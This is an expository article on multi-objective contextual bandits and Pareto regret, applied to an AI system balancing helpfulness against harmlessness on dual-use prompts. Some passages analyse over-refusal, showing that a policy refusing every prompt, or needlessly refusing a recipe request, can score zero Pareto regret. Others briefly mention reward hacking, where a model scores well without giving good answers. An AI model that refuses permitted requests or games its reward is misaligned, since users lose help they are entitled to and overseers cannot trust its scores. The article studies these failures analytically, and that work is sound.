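# Contextual Pareto regret and weighted rewards when an AI must choose between helpful and harmless responses

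## Choosing a response online when it has two scores

A multi-objective contextual bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice. In each round, a learner sees some information, picks one option, and receives several scores for it, one for each objective. The model fits an AI system that reads a prompt, gives one response, and gets one score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The learning is "online" when the system adjusts its choices as the scores come in, without waiting for a complete dataset. The two scores agree well enough on most prompts but conflict on others, such as a chemistry question whose answer would help both a student and a poisoner. For those prompts, the system needs a way to trade one score against the other.

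### The contextual bandit

The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, which are called "one-armed bandits". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler who faces several machines that look identical but pay differently. Each machine is an arm, and its payouts vary randomly around a fixed average that the gambler does not know. After pulling an arm, the gambler learns only what that arm paid, not what the others would have paid.

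With such limited feedback, a gambler who settles on the first machine that pays well may never discover a better one, but continuing to sample every machine wastes money on the bad ones. Trying machines to gain information is called exploration, and playing the one that looks best so far is called exploitation.

Regret is the total the gambler would win on average by pulling the best arm every round, minus the sum of the average payouts of the arms the gambler pulled. If the best arm pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.4, a gambler who pulls the worse arm in 20 of 100 rounds has a regret of 20 × 0.2 = 4. The gambler cannot calculate regret while playing because the averages are unknown. Analysts use it to compare algorithms, and look for ones whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

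A contextual bandit adds information that arrives before each choice. In one of Slivkins's examples a news site knows something about each visitor, picks a headline to show, and observes whether the visitor clicks. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner observes a context (the visitor's profile).
2. It picks one arm (a headline).
3. It receives a reward for that arm only (a click or no click).

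A sports headline may be the best choice for one visitor and the worst for the next, so no single arm is best overall. What the learner needs is a good policy, a rule that picks an arm for each context, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) accordingly takes a policy as the natural benchmark. Write *x*ₜ for the context in round *t*, *a*ₜ for the arm the learner chose, and μ(*a* | *x*) for the average reward of arm *a* in context *x*. Regret after *T* rounds is then

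regret(*T*) = Σₜ [ maxₐ μ(*a* | *x*ₜ) − μ(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ) ].

The comparison is always with the best arm for the context that actually came up.

### Two scores and the Pareto front

*Multi-objective Contextual Bandit Problem with Similarity Information* (Turğay, Öner and Tekin, 2018) keeps this protocol but makes the reward a vector, with one noisy score per objective. Its examples include medical diagnosis, where a test should correctly identify both sick people (sensitivity) and healthy people (specificity). Usually no arm is best on every objective, so the "max" in the formula above no longer has a meaning and must be replaced.

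Arms can instead be compared by dominance. In a given context, one arm dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. An arm that no other arm dominates is Pareto optimal, and the Pareto optimal arms for a context make up its Pareto front. The front generally changes with the context.

Safety researchers call a prompt "dual-use" when it has both innocent and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) discusses a request for the electrical details of setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which might come from a fireworks technician or from someone planning harm. OpenAI's o3, a model trained with refusals, answered the request in full but flatly refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. OpenAI taught later models to reply in one of three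 ways: with a direct answer, a restricted high-level answer, or a refusal that offers alternatives.

Suppose a system has four candidate responses to a prompt of this kind. The invented scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better on both.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Which responses dominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | None |
| Careful partial answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
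| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | None |
| Careless answer | 0.3 | 0.1 | Full answer, careful partial answer |

The careless answer gets much of the technical matter wrong and still reveals something dangerous. The full answer and the careful partial answer both score higher on helpfulness and harmlessness, so they both dominate it. One dominating response is enough to rule it out, even though the refusal does not dominate it, because the refusal is slightly less helpful. Among the other three responses, any gain in helpfulness comes with a loss in harmlessness, so all three are Pareto optimal and form the front for this prompt.

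Dominance provides no ranking within the front. The full answer and the refusal are simply incomparable, even though most people would have a view about which one suits a question about explosives. To choose between them somebody has to add a judgement about how much each score matters, and the simplest way to add it is a weighted sum:

weighted sum = *w*₁ × helpfulness + *w*₂ × harmlessness.

The weights set how much a gain in one score counts against a loss in the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness, arguing that harmful content is a much worse failure than a mediocre answer. With weights of one half each, the full answer in the example scores 0.55, the careful partial answer and the refusal each score 0.50, and the careless answer scores 0.20. A system that maximises the weighted sum therefore gives the full answer.

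A scalarisation is any rule that turns a reward vector into one number, and the weighted sum is the linear kind. The weighted sum is practical because a single number makes the problem an ordinary contextual bandit again, so the usual definitions of best arm and regret apply, as do many existing algorithms.

### Language models as bandits

When a language model answers a prompt, the prompt is the context and each possible response is an arm. The model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every response given the prompt and then draws one.

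The reward vector comes from human raters or from reward models, which are trained to predict what raters would prefer. Safe RLHF, a method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on, collects separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness and trains one model on each set. Yuan and colleagues also use two reward models, each giving a score between 0 and 1. Evaluators also score helpfulness and harm separately when they test finished systems. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used one AI grader to rate each response's helpfulness from 1 to 4, ignoring safety, and another to rate the severity of any harm from 0 to 3.

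RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well on rewards learned from human comparisons. When the model gives single replies, this is a contextual bandit almost by construction. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, uses the term "bandit environment". Human labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model replied to a random customer prompt, the reward model scored the reply, and the episode ended. The reply did not affect which prompt came next, as it could in a general reinforcement-learning problem. The mapping works less well for long conversations, because each reply shapes what the user writes afterwards.

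RLHF does add one thing to the textbook bandit, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually the same language model as it stood before this stage of training. The objective becomes

expected reward − (1/η) × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. In the description given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the model must pay for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference. There are two common reasons for charging it, both of which appear in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025). The penalty discourages reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good, and it helps the model keep its command of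 language. According to Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, nearly all RLHF practice with language models uses this form.

In a plain bandit, the best policy picks the top arm every time. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(η × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the rewards are the equal-weight sums from the example, the reference model gives each of the four responses a probability of 25%, and η is 5, then the best policy gives the full answer 36.6% of the time, the careful partial answer and the refusal 28.5% each, and the careless answer 6.4%. Weakening the penalty moves the policy towards always giving the full answer, but every response that was possible under the reference model stays possible. Wu, Yang and colleagues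 (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of exp(η) from its value under the reference model.

### Where the mapping is loose

The most obvious difficulty in treating responses as a bandit's arms is their number. A gambler can try every machine once, but in the bandit version set out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a language model's arms are all the strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) up to some maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, far too many to list, let alone to work out which are Pareto optimal. A system can instead sample a shortlist and choose from that. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), for example,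 includes experiments that sample four responses per prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. A Pareto front found this way is relative to the shortlist, and a response that was never sampled may dominate every candidate on it.

A second difficulty is that the bandit protocol gives the learner a number for the arm it chose, while RLHF commonly collects comparisons, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, as Wu and colleagues note. In each round of the online procedure Wu and colleagues study, the current model and the reference model each produce a response, and the rater says which is better. The usual way to convert comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their hidden scores. A is preferred half the time when the scores are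 equal and about 73% of the time when its score is higher by one.

Comparisons therefore reveal only the differences between scores, not their absolute levels. Dominance is unaffected, since adding the same amount to every response's helpfulness leaves the order unchanged. But a harmlessness score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning when it comes from comparisons alone. The problem is smaller where graders can give absolute scores, and Zhao and colleagues point to recent work on reasoning and on safety that assumes such scores exist.

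A single overall comparison also hides the trade-off. The InstructGPT team acknowledged that its criteria could conflict when a user asks for something potentially harmful. It told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. These instructions acted as implicit weights. A reward vector is available only when raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

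Finally, the scores are estimates, which is probably the most serious gap. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Bandit theory assumes that noise averages out over many rounds, but a reward model's mistakes may not, because a model that overrates a certain style of answer will overrate it every time. A reward model also may not measure the quality it is named for. In tests reported in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), models trained only on harmlessness did better than models trained only on helpfulness on some demanding helpfulness tasks, including factual accuracy and precise instruction-following.

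The careful partial answer in the middle row of the example scores 0.5, but real answers of this kind are harder to score. Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers to dual-use prompts were often unsafe when they stayed on the risky topic, even if they left out the procedural detail. Answers that first recast the request as a safer task and then addressed it concretely were unsafe much less often.

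### The claim about weighted sums

In the example, equal weights select a response that scores 0.2 on harmlessness, although a response that scores 0.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness was available. Weighted sums are often criticised for results like this. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) observes that nearly all earlier work on RLHF with several objectives uses a weighted sum, and warns that the resulting model may heavily favour one objective at the expense of another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a specific case of this problem, in which helpfulness can outweigh safety.

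Practitioners also meet this problem outside safety. The reward described in *What Broke & Why* (2026) combines a term for correct answers with four terms for good conduct, such as keeping costs down. It produced better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone, but the conduct terms are often easier to score well on, so a model can increase its reward without giving more accurate answers. Helpfulness can suffer too. In experiments reported in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), methods that concentrated on harmlessness typically sacrificed a good deal of helpfulness.

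The bandit literature contains a similar warning about learners that consider only one objective. Turğay and colleagues write that learning the best arm for a single objective can jeopardise the others, and Lu, Wang and colleagues (2019) make much the same point in *Multi-Objective Generalized Linear Bandits* about applying a standard algorithm to one objective. This supports the complaint less than it may appear to, because a weighted sum with two positive weights takes both objectives into account.

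Most of these sources describe a problem that can occur, which few would dispute. A stronger complaint is that a system that maximises one weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness on each prompt will systematically sacrifice one of the two. This complaint blames the rule itself rather than badly chosen weights or an inaccurate reward model.

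## Contextual Pareto regret defined and computed

Testing this complaint requires a measure of loss that does not assume a set of weights. Contextual Pareto regret compares the chosen response with the whole Pareto front for its prompt, because a prompt that sets helpfulness against harmlessness has no single best response to serve as the benchmark for ordinary regret. A response on the front has zero regret, and a dominated response generally has more regret the further it falls below the front.

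### From fixed arms to changing prompts

Drugan and Nowe proposed Pareto regret for bandits without contexts in their 2013 paper *Designing multi-objective multi-armed bandits algorithms*. They took the idea from ε-dominance, a technique in multi-objective optimisation for measuring how far a solution lies from the front. The regret for pulling an arm once is the smallest amount that must be added to its average reward on every objective so that no arm on the front beats the result. In one of their examples, two dominated arms have average rewards of (0.51, 0.51) and (0.50, 0.50). An arm on the front at (0.52, 0.54) beats the first by at least 0.01 on both objectives and the second by at least 0.02, and those amounts are their regrets.

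Drugan and Nowe assumed that nobody could say in advance that one Pareto optimal arm was better than another, so pulling any of them adds no regret.

Tekin and Turğay (2017) added contexts in *Multi-objective Contextual Multi-armed Bandit with a Dominant Objective*. They had two objectives, one of which took priority over the other. They call the priority objective "dominant", which is unrelated to one arm dominating another. In one of their applications, a radio user sees the signal quality of several channels before choosing a channel and a transmission rate. The best options depend on the signal, so the Pareto front must be recomputed in each round. Turğay and colleagues then extended the measure to any number of objectives and removed the priority.

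### The formal definition

Let μ(*a* | *x*) now stand for the vector of average scores that response *a* receives on prompt *x*. The Pareto gap of the response is

Δ(*a* | *x*) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : no response to *x* dominates μ(*a* | *x*) + (ε, ε) }.

The symbol "inf" (infimum) picks out the threshold: any larger ε is enough to free the response from domination, and any smaller one is not. Contextual Pareto regret after *T* rounds is the sum of the gaps of the chosen responses:

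PR(*T*) = Σₜ Δ(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ).

The gaps use average scores, so a dominated response still adds its full gap to the total even if one rater happens to score it highly.

Drugan and Nowe originally required the raised scores to be incomparable with every arm on the front, meaning ahead on one objective and behind on another. This fails when one response scores 0.9 on both objectives and its only rival scores 0.6 on both. Adding less than 0.3 to both of the rival's scores leaves it dominated, adding exactly 0.3 produces a tie, and adding more makes the rival dominate. The two are never incomparable in that sense, so the gap has no value. Requiring only that nothing dominates the raised scores gives the sensible answer, 0.3. Guan and Xu (2026), in *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits*, found the same fault in a related definition from 2023. Lu and colleagues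 had already avoided the problem in 2019 by asking how much an arm needs before it becomes Pareto optimal.

A response's gap Δ(*a* | *x*) depends on the prompt *x*. On the pyrotechnics prompt, nothing dominated the refusal, so its gap was 0. If a user asks for a bread recipe, a full answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness, and a refusal might again score 0.1 and 0.9, losing a little harmlessness because it treats an innocent person as a suspect. The full answer dominates the refusal, which has a gap of 0.05. Suppose a system gives the careless answer to the pyrotechnics prompt (a gap of 0.2, as worked out below), refuses when the same prompt comes up again, and then refuses the recipe request. Its contextual Pareto regret is 0.2 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.25.

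A measure that ignored context would not show that refusing the recipe request is a mistake. If the two prompts are equally common, refusing averages 0.9 on harmlessness and answering in full averages 0.575. No other kind of response averages as high as refusing, so always refusing would look Pareto optimal.

### Computing the gap

Raising ε step by step until domination stops would be a clumsy way to find the gap, and there is a shortcut. A rival goes on dominating the raised response for as long as ε is smaller than the rival's lead on every objective, which means smaller than its smallest lead. To escape all the rivals, ε has to reach the largest of these smallest leads. In symbols,

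Δ(*a* | *x*) = max over *b* of min over *i* of [ μᵢ(*b* | *x*) − μᵢ(*a* | *x*) ],

where *b* runs over all the responses and *i* over the objectives. Because *b* can be the chosen response itself, whose lead over itself is zero, the result is never negative.

For the careless answer, which scores 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, the calculation runs as follows.

| Rival | Lead on helpfulness | Lead on harmlessness | Smaller lead |
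|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Careful partial answer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Refusal | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The largest figure in the last column is 0.2, so the gap is 0.2. Adding 0.2 brings the careless answer to (0.5, 0.3), where it ties with the careful partial answer on helpfulness but still scores lower on harmlessness. Any further increase puts it ahead on helpfulness, and no other answer dominates it.

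Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits*, define the gap as the largest amount by which some other arm improves on the chosen one in every objective at once. This is probably the easiest definition to remember. The careful partial answer improves on the chosen response by at least 0.2 on both scores, and no other response improves on both by more.

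Guan and Xu apply the same max–min formula to totals. They study adversarial bandits, in which an opponent may set the rewards differently in every round, so an arm has no fixed average. They add up the learner's scores over all rounds, then measure how far the best fixed arm beats that total on every objective. This can give a different result from measuring the gap in each round and adding up the gaps. For example, three arms could be worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), none of which dominates another. A learner who pulls the first arm and then the second has a gap of zero each time, so the gaps add up to zero. But the learner's total is (1, 1), and pulling the third arm twice would have given (1.2, 1.2), so the regret on totals is 0.2. Contextual Pareto regret adds up the gaps, so it can be zero even when individually defensible choices produce a poor total.

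### Weights that adapt to the choice

The Pareto gap can also be written with weights, even though nobody has to choose them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove this for reinforcement learning in general, where whole policies take the place of single responses. For one prompt and a fixed list of responses, their formula becomes

Δ(*a* | *x*) = max over *b* of min over *w* of [ *w*₁ × (lead of *b* on helpfulness) + *w*₂ × (lead of *b* on harmlessness) ],

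where the weights are not negative and add up to one. Qiu and colleagues take *b* only from the Pareto front, which makes no difference to the answer here.

The formula agrees with the max–min calculation because a weighted average is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest number. When the rival is the careful partial answer, the leads are 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, so the minimising weights are 1 and 0, and the weighted lead is 0.2. When the rival is the full answer, the leads are 0.6 and 0.1, so all the weight goes on harmlessness and the weighted lead is 0.1.

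The weights are therefore whichever ones make the chosen response look best, and they can differ for each rival. Any fixed weighted sum gives the careless answer a larger gap. With equal weights, it falls 0.35 short of the full answer. The fixed weights that give the smallest gap, about 0.47 on helpfulness and 0.53 on harmlessness, still leave it 0.33 short of the best response. The gap would also be 0.33 if random mixtures of responses counted as rivals, as they do in effective Pareto regret. Elahi and colleagues state the general rule that an arm's Pareto gap is never larger than its one-round regret under any weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add up to one.

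Putting all the weight on one objective is a special case of this rule. The gap never exceeds the loss on any single objective, so the most helpful response available has a gap of zero however harmful it is. Davoodi and Maghsudi (2025), in *Stochastic Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, regard this as the most serious fault of Pareto regret, since an algorithm that optimizes one objective and neglects the rest can appear to do very well. They propose a stricter standard that limits the learner's shortfall on every objective at once.

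The criticism is fair if Pareto regret is supposed to measure overall quality, but it is more defensible as a measure of waste. A positive gap means that some available response was better on both scores by at least that amount, so everyone who cares about the two scores should agree that the choice was a mistake, however they weight them.

Qiu and colleagues make the more practical objection that minimising the gap gives no control over where on the Pareto front the learner ends up, because the learner does not set the weights. A developer who wanted a cautious assistant could not use this method to ask for one.

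### Dependence on units

Pareto regret is only partly free of preferences, although it is often presented as entirely so. Whether one response dominates another depends only on which response scores higher on each objective. But measuring the size of the gap involves adding the same number to both scores, which treats one unit of helpfulness as equivalent to one unit of harmlessness.

If a developer multiplies every harmlessness score by ten, so that the scale runs from 0 to 10, each response keeps its rank on both objectives and the front stays the same. But the careless answer's gap rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The full answer now leads the careless answer by 0.6 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, so the smaller of its two leads is 0.6. The careful partial answer leads by 0.2 and 4, so the smaller of its leads is still 0.2. The full answer therefore replaces the careful partial answer as the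 rival that determines the gap.

Rescaling can reverse which of two mistakes counts as worse. If we add to the example a vague answer that scores 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness, its gap on the original scale is 0.25, which is larger than the careless answer's. After rescaling, its gap is 0.35, which is much smaller than the careless answer's. Rescaling could also reverse the ranking of two learning algorithms that make different kinds of mistakes.

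In *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits*, Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues (2020) use a learner that switches a simulated robot between a safe controller and a high-performing one. They explicitly assume that the scores have been normalised so that a unit matters equally on every objective, which is a judgement about relative importance, much like choosing weights.

For language models the judgement may go unnoticed, because the scale often comes from a reward model. Adding a constant to every harmlessness score does not change the gap, which depends only on differences between scores. But if raters agree more consistently about harm than about helpfulness, the Bradley–Terry model will spread the harmlessness scores further apart, and the gaps will change even though nobody has decided that harm matters more.

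One way to avoid the problem is to count mistakes without measuring their size. Elahi and colleagues study "Pareto-violation regret", which adds one for every dominated choice. Rescaling does not change the count, but a trivial mistake counts as much as a terrible one. The count also includes a few dominated responses whose gap is zero.

### Other measures of regret

Several other measures are also called regret in problems with more than one objective, and their values for the same response can be very different. The table shows the loss, on the original scale, from choosing each of the four original responses to the pyrotechnics prompt once.

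| Response | Pareto gap | Loss on helpfulness | Loss on harmlessness | Loss on equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Careful partial answer | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Careless answer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

The two middle columns give a separate regret for each objective, comparing the chosen response with the best available on that objective alone. Guan and Xu (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, call this marginal regret. It is the most direct measure of a sacrifice. The full answer gives up 0.7 of harmlessness, for example, even though its Pareto gap is zero. The drawback is that both figures can be zero only if one response is best on both objectives.

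Tekin and Turğay also compute a separate regret for each objective, but they measure both against the same benchmark, which is the arm that is best on the priority objective, with ties broken by the other objective. If harmlessness has priority, the benchmark here is the refusal. The careless answer then has a regret of 0.8 on harmlessness and −0.2 on helpfulness. The second value is negative because the careless answer is more helpful than refusing.

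Gohari and colleagues reduce the separate losses to one number by taking the larger. Their "maximal loss" is the amount that must be added to each of a response's scores before it dominates all the others. It is 0.7 for the full answer, 0.8 for both the refusal and the careless answer, and 0.4 for the careful partial answer. The measure is the pessimistic counterpart of the Pareto gap and favours compromise. It doesn't distinguish the refusal from the careless answer, although only one of them is dominated.

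The last column shows scalarised regret, which is the highest available weighted sum minus the weighted sum of the chosen response, using fixed weights. It ranks every response, but the ranking holds only for someone who accepts the weights. Drugan and Nowe also define this measure, but object that using it with many sets of weights produces a collection of unrelated regrets and no overall measure of the learner's performance.

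Hypervolume regret applies to a set of responses and has no column in the table. With two objectives, each response covers the rectangle between a fixed reference point and its own pair of scores, and the set's hypervolume is the total area covered, counting any overlap once. In *Top-k Pareto Bandits*, Gutowski, Chhel and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose several arms per round and define its regret as the largest hypervolume of any set of that size minus the hypervolume of the chosen set. With a reference point of (0, 0), the full answer and the careful partial answer cover an area of 0.33, the most for any two of the four responses. The full answer and the refusal cover 0.25, so choosing that pair gives a regret of 0.08.

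Hypervolume rewards variety along the front. Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret*, uses it to judge how well a learner explores a diverse set of trade-offs. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) uses hypervolume to measure how well the front is learned and scalarised regret to measure the loss under a stated preference. Hypervolume suits a developer who wants a set of trade-offs to choose from later, but a user who sends one prompt and gets one reply sees only one point on the front.

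## What zero Pareto regret allows

A system that refuses every prompt can have a contextual Pareto regret of zero. The only condition is that, on each prompt, refusing is at least as harmless as anything else the system could have said. The proof takes two lines:

1. If a response has the highest harmlessness score for its prompt, no rival leads it on harmlessness, so every rival's smallest lead is zero or less.
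2. The Pareto gap is the largest of those smallest leads and cannot be negative, so it is zero.

The same proof works for helpfulness, so on the pyrotechnics prompt both the refusal and the full answer have a gap of zero. If the prompt comes up 1,000 times, always refusing gives up 800 points of helpfulness and always answering in full gives up 700 points of harmlessness, yet both have a Pareto regret of zero.

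Refusing to give the bread recipe had a positive gap only because the refusal scored slightly lower on harmlessness. The gap was just 0.05, even though the refusal scored 0.8 lower on helpfulness.

This also makes Pareto regret a poor measure of learning. If a system starts out refusing everything, and refusing is the most harmless choice, trying an answer cannot reduce its regret.

### Ties on innocent prompts

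Suppose the graders decide that refusing a recipe request does no harm, and give both the refusal and a good answer full marks for harmlessness. The refusal now scores (0.1, 1.0) and the good answer scores (0.9, 1.0). The good answer dominates the refusal because it is equally harmless and far more helpful. But the refusal's gap is zero, because adding any positive amount to both of its scores puts its harmlessness above 1.0, and the good answer no longer dominates it.

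In their paper on stochastic bandits, Guan and Xu use a similar pair, (1, 1) and (1, 0), to prove that an arm can have a zero gap without being Pareto optimal. Qiu and colleagues give the general rule that a choice has a zero gap exactly when it is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is strictly better on every objective. In one of their examples, an arm worth (0.8, 0.2) is weakly optimal although another arm is worth (0.8, 0.7). Earlier work had shown only that Pareto optimal choices have a zero gap.

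Such ties are probably common when graders use coarse scales. On the four-point harm scale that Uppaal and colleagues used, a recipe and a refusal would presumably both get 0. Finer scores do not help much. If the good answer scored 0.001 higher than the refusal on harmlessness, 1,000 needless refusals would add up to a Pareto regret of only 1 but a loss of 800 points of helpfulness.

The problem is worse when all the responses tie on one objective. In their paper on adversarial bandits, Guan and Xu point out that adding an objective on which every arm always scores the same gives every policy zero Pareto regret. Many ordinary prompts may have such an objective. If every reply to an arithmetic question gets the top score for harmlessness, a wrong answer has the same gap as a right one, so Pareto regret no longer measures helpfulness.

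Pareto-violation regret counts dominated choices, so it would detect the wrong sum and the needless recipe refusal, but not the system that always refuses the pyrotechnics prompt, because no other response dominates that refusal.

### Why one objective is enough

Xu and Klabjan (2023) base a learning method on this property in *Pareto Regret Analyses in Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandit*. The gap in a single round never exceeds the loss on any one objective, and they prove the same for regret on total rewards.

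Xu and Klabjan's algorithm therefore picks one objective before it starts and runs a standard bandit algorithm on it, ignoring the others. When each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, it uses UCB (upper confidence bound), which plays the arm with the highest plausible average reward, and Pareto regret grows no faster than log *T*. When an adversary sets the rewards, it uses EXP3.P, a randomised algorithm, and Pareto regret grows roughly as √*T*. These are the usual rates for a bandit with one objective, and Xu and Klabjan prove lower bounds of the same order.

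The guarantee holds whichever objective is chosen. Xu and Klabjan suggest that a recommendation service might choose clicks if clicks matter most to it. For an AI system, the guarantee would hold with either harmlessness alone or helpfulness alone as the objective.

The adversarial paper by Guan and Xu extends the result on totals to any fixed weighted average of the objectives, matching the rule that Elahi and colleagues state for single rounds. A learner with low regret on a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness therefore also has low Pareto regret, whatever the weights. Low Pareto regret does not show that a weighted sum treats both objectives well, which limits its use in the dispute about weighted sums. A policy that always refuses can have zero Pareto regret.

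### Committing to a single winner

In their stochastic paper, Guan and Xu ask whether a learner can do better by choosing the objective carefully. The best arm's lead over the second best varies by objective, and a larger lead makes the best arm easier to identify. The largest such lead on any objective is *g*†, but the learner does not know in advance which objective has it.

Their algorithm, called Width-guided, pulls each arm once and then keeps a confidence interval for every arm on every objective. The interval is the average score so far, plus or minus √(2 log *T* / *N*), where *N* is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. In each later round it does the following:

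1. On each objective, it finds the two arms whose intervals reach highest.
2. If one arm's whole interval lies above the other's on some objective, it commits to that arm for all remaining rounds.
3. Otherwise, it takes the objective on which the two intervals are widest in total and pulls the arm with the wider interval.

Guan and Xu prove that the expected Pareto regret is at most of order *K* log *T* / *g*†, where *K* is the number of arms. Until the algorithm commits, each pull adds regret of at most four times the half-width of the pulled arm's interval, and that half-width is still at least *g*†/4. Since intervals narrow with every pull, the algorithm can pull each arm only about 32 log *T* / *g*†² times before then. Summing the regret over these pulls gives at most about 64 log *T* / *g*† per arm. After the algorithm commits, regret stops growing unless the intervals were wrong, which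 is very unlikely.

The number of objectives does not appear in the main term of the bound. If the best arm leads by 0.001 on one objective and by 1 on another, the bound depends on the lead of 1. The bound for learning the best arm on the harder objective would be 1,000 times larger.

The bound requires *g*† to be positive, so at least one objective must have a sole winner. Guan and Xu also consider only problems where every arm that is best on some objective, including tied arms, is Pareto optimal. The tied recipe refusal violates this second condition, but the algorithm still works because no arm can dominate a sole winner. On the recipe prompt, only helpfulness has a sole winner, so the algorithm would settle on the good answer.

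The lower bound uses problems in which each arm has the same score on every objective. These reduce to ordinary bandit problems, and a classical result shows that no algorithm that performs well across all of them can improve on the order *K* log *T* / *g*† in general, though some problems may be easier.

Suppose the pyrotechnics prompt keeps recurring and its four responses are the arms. The full answer leads on helpfulness by 0.4 and the refusal leads on harmlessness by 0.4, so *g*† is 0.4 either way. The algorithm ends up either always answering in full or always refusing, depending on chance. It will almost never settle on the careful partial answer, which is best on neither objective.

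Guan and Xu tested the algorithm on two real datasets. In the Spotify data, the arms are music genres and the six objectives are track features such as popularity and energy. In the KuaiRec data, the arms are videos and the 26 objectives are how much of a video different groups of viewers watched. Each test used ten arms and a million rounds. The "misleading" tests contained dominated arms that looked nearly optimal. In the "friendly" tests, mistaking a dominated arm for an optimal one added little regret, and in the "easy" tests the arms were clearly separated.

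They also measured fairness using each arm's worst score across the objectives. The fairness loss in a round is the highest of any arm's worst score minus the chosen arm's worst score. The table compares their algorithm with a version of UCB that uses a fixed set of weighted sums.

| Test | Pareto regret, Width-guided | Pareto regret, weighted-sum UCB | Fairness loss, Width-guided | Fairness loss, weighted-sum UCB |
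|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, misleading | 3.05 | 1,435 | 127,000 | 107,000 |
| Spotify, friendly | 0.12 | 65 | 140,000 | 155,000 |
| Spotify, easy | 0.69 | 1,198 | 223,000 | 125,000 |
| KuaiRec, misleading | 8.00 | 2,159 | 28,500 | 19,500 |
| KuaiRec, friendly | 0.19 | 48 | 16,700 | 22,700 |
| KuaiRec, easy | 7.53 | 1,789 | 12 | 3,310 |

Width-guided had the lowest Pareto regret of the four methods in every test. The next-best method's regret was 111 to 591 times higher on Spotify, but only 1.2 to 16 times higher on KuaiRec. The comparison somewhat favors Width-guided, because Guan and Xu tuned the width of its intervals on separate data and left the other methods at their published settings. The tuned intervals are also much narrower than the ones in the theorem, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover these runs.

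The fairness results were mixed and varied widely between runs. On the easy Spotify test, Width-guided had a Pareto regret of less than 1 after a million rounds, but its worst score fell short of the best available by an average of 0.22 per round, the largest loss of any method. It probably did well on the easy KuaiRec test because the front there had only one arm, so there was no trade-off to make.

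### Adding a requirement of balance

Ann and Oh (2026), in *Blessings of Multiple Good Arms in Multi-Objective Linear Bandits*, share Davoodi and Maghsudi's objection to Pareto regret, and add that serving only one objective defeats the purpose of having several. Xu and Klabjan themselves had ended their paper by suggesting that a measure of unfairness be developed as well. The usual reply to the objection is to keep Pareto regret and also require balance.

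Drugan and Nowe proposed the oldest version in 2013. As Ann and Oh restate it, unfairness is the variance in how often the learner pulls each arm on the Pareto front, so it is zero when the learner pulls them all equally often. Ann and Oh object that this can be computed only in simulation, because in practice nobody knows which arms are on the front, and that it treats all Pareto optimal arms as equally important.

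Their alternative, effective Pareto fairness, starts from weights. For a given set of weights, count the share of rounds in which the learner's choice came within a small tolerance ε of the best weighted sum. The fairness index is the lowest expected share for any set of weights:

index = min over *w* of (expected share of rounds in which the choice is within ε of the best for *w*).

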